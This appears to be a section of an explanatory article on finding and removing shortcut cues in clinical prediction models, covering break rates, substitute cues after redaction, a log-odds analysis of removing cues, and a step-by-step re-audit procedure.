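A false-positive rate covers only patients without the condition, so it improves whenever the model flags fewer of them. The break rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, including those about patients who have the condition. Suppose 20 of 100 patients use drugs, and a model flags all 20 and also 40 of the other 80. With a new prompt, it flags only 8 of the users and 16 of the others. The false-positive rate falls from 50% to 20%, but 12 of the model's 60 correct answers are now wrong, a break rate of 20%.

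Sakib and colleagues excluded cases where the original output matched none of the allowed answers, but counted such output as wrong when it came after a correction. Step-by-step answers are long and may not end in the requested form, so part of the 47.5% could be formatting failures. Sakib and colleagues don't report how many were. An auditor who tries such prompting should therefore count unusable answers separately from wrong ones. The studies also differ in their models and prompts, since the earlier result came mainly from models with about 70 billion parameters that were also given solved examples.

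### Substitute cues

A model can often infer a deleted cue from the surrounding text, which was already a concern with the masked discharge terms. Patient traits are even harder to hide because they affect so much of the wording. Adam and colleagues removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes, then ran a simulation to test whether the remaining text could still produce biased decisions. They invented a treatment that eligible Black patients received less often than eligible White patients, and trained a model to recommend it based on the redacted notes. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10.

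A model can also switch to a different cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified model that adds up independent pieces of evidence to work out when this does damage. The weight of each piece is the logarithm of the odds that it points to the right answer. Suppose in a sepsis dataset the signs of illness are right for 88% of patients, a stated diagnosis for 95% and a template heading for 82%. The signs of illness then have a weight of log(0.88 / 0.12) = 2.0, the stated diagnosis 2.9 and the template heading 1.5. The table shows the total weights for notes in which the signs of illness are right, with the weight of any misleading cue subtracted. A positive total means a correct prediction.

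| Cue removed | Neither cue misleads | Only heading misleads | Only diagnosis misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Heading | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Diagnosis | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Removing the heading makes the model wrong about notes where only the diagnosis misleads, because the heading had helped offset the diagnosis. The worst case still improves, from −2.4 to −0.9, and Alavi proves that it always does in this model. Removing only the diagnosis makes the model right in every column, because the heading weighs less than the signs of illness. An auditor who can't remove every cue should therefore start with the strongest.

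Real networks showed the same pattern on images. Alavi trained a network to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where both the background and a watermark were clues to the answer. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. There is little evidence for text. In Alavi's one language experiment, training on all 12 kinds of rewritten sentence worked at least as well as selecting the kinds that mattered. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also calls for more methods that work outside vision.

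Training on edited examples is also risky if some edits make the label wrong. In the bird experiment, Alavi pasted the wrong bird into 5% of the edited photographs without changing the label. With only the background covered, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Clinicians therefore need to check edits meant for training in the same way as edits meant for testing.

### The re-audit

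A repaired model is a new model, and evidence about the old one doesn't carry over. The auditor should use notes that played no part in finding or repairing the shortcut, and leave them unaltered except for the test edits:

1. Repeat the intervention test on the removed cue, with a harmless edit for comparison. Measure the change in the model's score and not just how often the answer flips. When Alavi gave a network eight redundant cues, changing one rarely flipped an answer because the others outvoted it. A test based on flips found no cues in three of five runs, while one based on scores found all eight.
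2. Test whether the rest of the note gives the cue away. Delete the cue, then train a separate classifier to guess whether it was there. If the guesses are good, the repaired model may be able to make them too.
3. Extract rules from the repaired model and search for new cues, including ones that earlier failed the test.
4. Report accuracy for every combination of cue and label, before and after the repair. An average would hide the damage in the third column of the table above.
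5. Change the illness and leave the wording alone, to make sure the model still responds to it.
6. Compare the repair with a sham one that deletes the same number of random words or features, and train each version with several random seeds.

If the audit finds a new cue, the auditor repairs the model and repeats the audit. Alavi's rule is to stop when no remaining candidate cue changes the score more than edits known to be irrelevant do. The rule covers only cues that somebody has thought to test, so a later change to the template or coding advice is a reason to repeat the audit.

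### When a lower score is the expected price

A model that stops using an informative cue should score lower on an ordinary test set, because the test set contains the same shortcut as the training data. In the sepsis example, if half of the patients have sepsis and the three pieces of evidence are independent, the original model is correct for 97% of patients. Removing the heading lowers this to 95%, and removing the stated diagnosis lowers it to 88%. The model without the heading therefore scores higher, even though it always follows the stated diagnosis and ignores the signs of illness, while the model without the stated diagnosis follows those signs.

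The drop can be much larger. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network told cats from dogs with 99.2% accuracy using four planted cues, but accuracy based on the animals themselves was only about 73%.

A lower score is expected if the losses are mostly cases where the cue had pointed to the right answer and the signs of illness were weak or misleading. Accuracy should rise, or at least hold steady, where the cue had pointed to the wrong answer. If it falls there too, or the model stops responding to changes in the illness, the repair has probably removed medical information. Ravuru and Srivastava saw this kind of loss when they erased the directions linked to their cues from BERT's internal states, which lowered ordinary accuracy on sentence pairs by about 15 points.

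Successfully removing a shortcut sometimes leaves a model too inaccurate to be useful. Yang and colleagues ask whether the information a model needs exists when clinicians most need help. If a patient's record contains no sign of sepsis before a doctor suspects it, no retraining will produce an early warning from that record. The hospital could collect more information, such as more frequent vital signs, or make the prediction later. It could also keep the model for a task where using the shortcut is legitimate, such as counting past cases.
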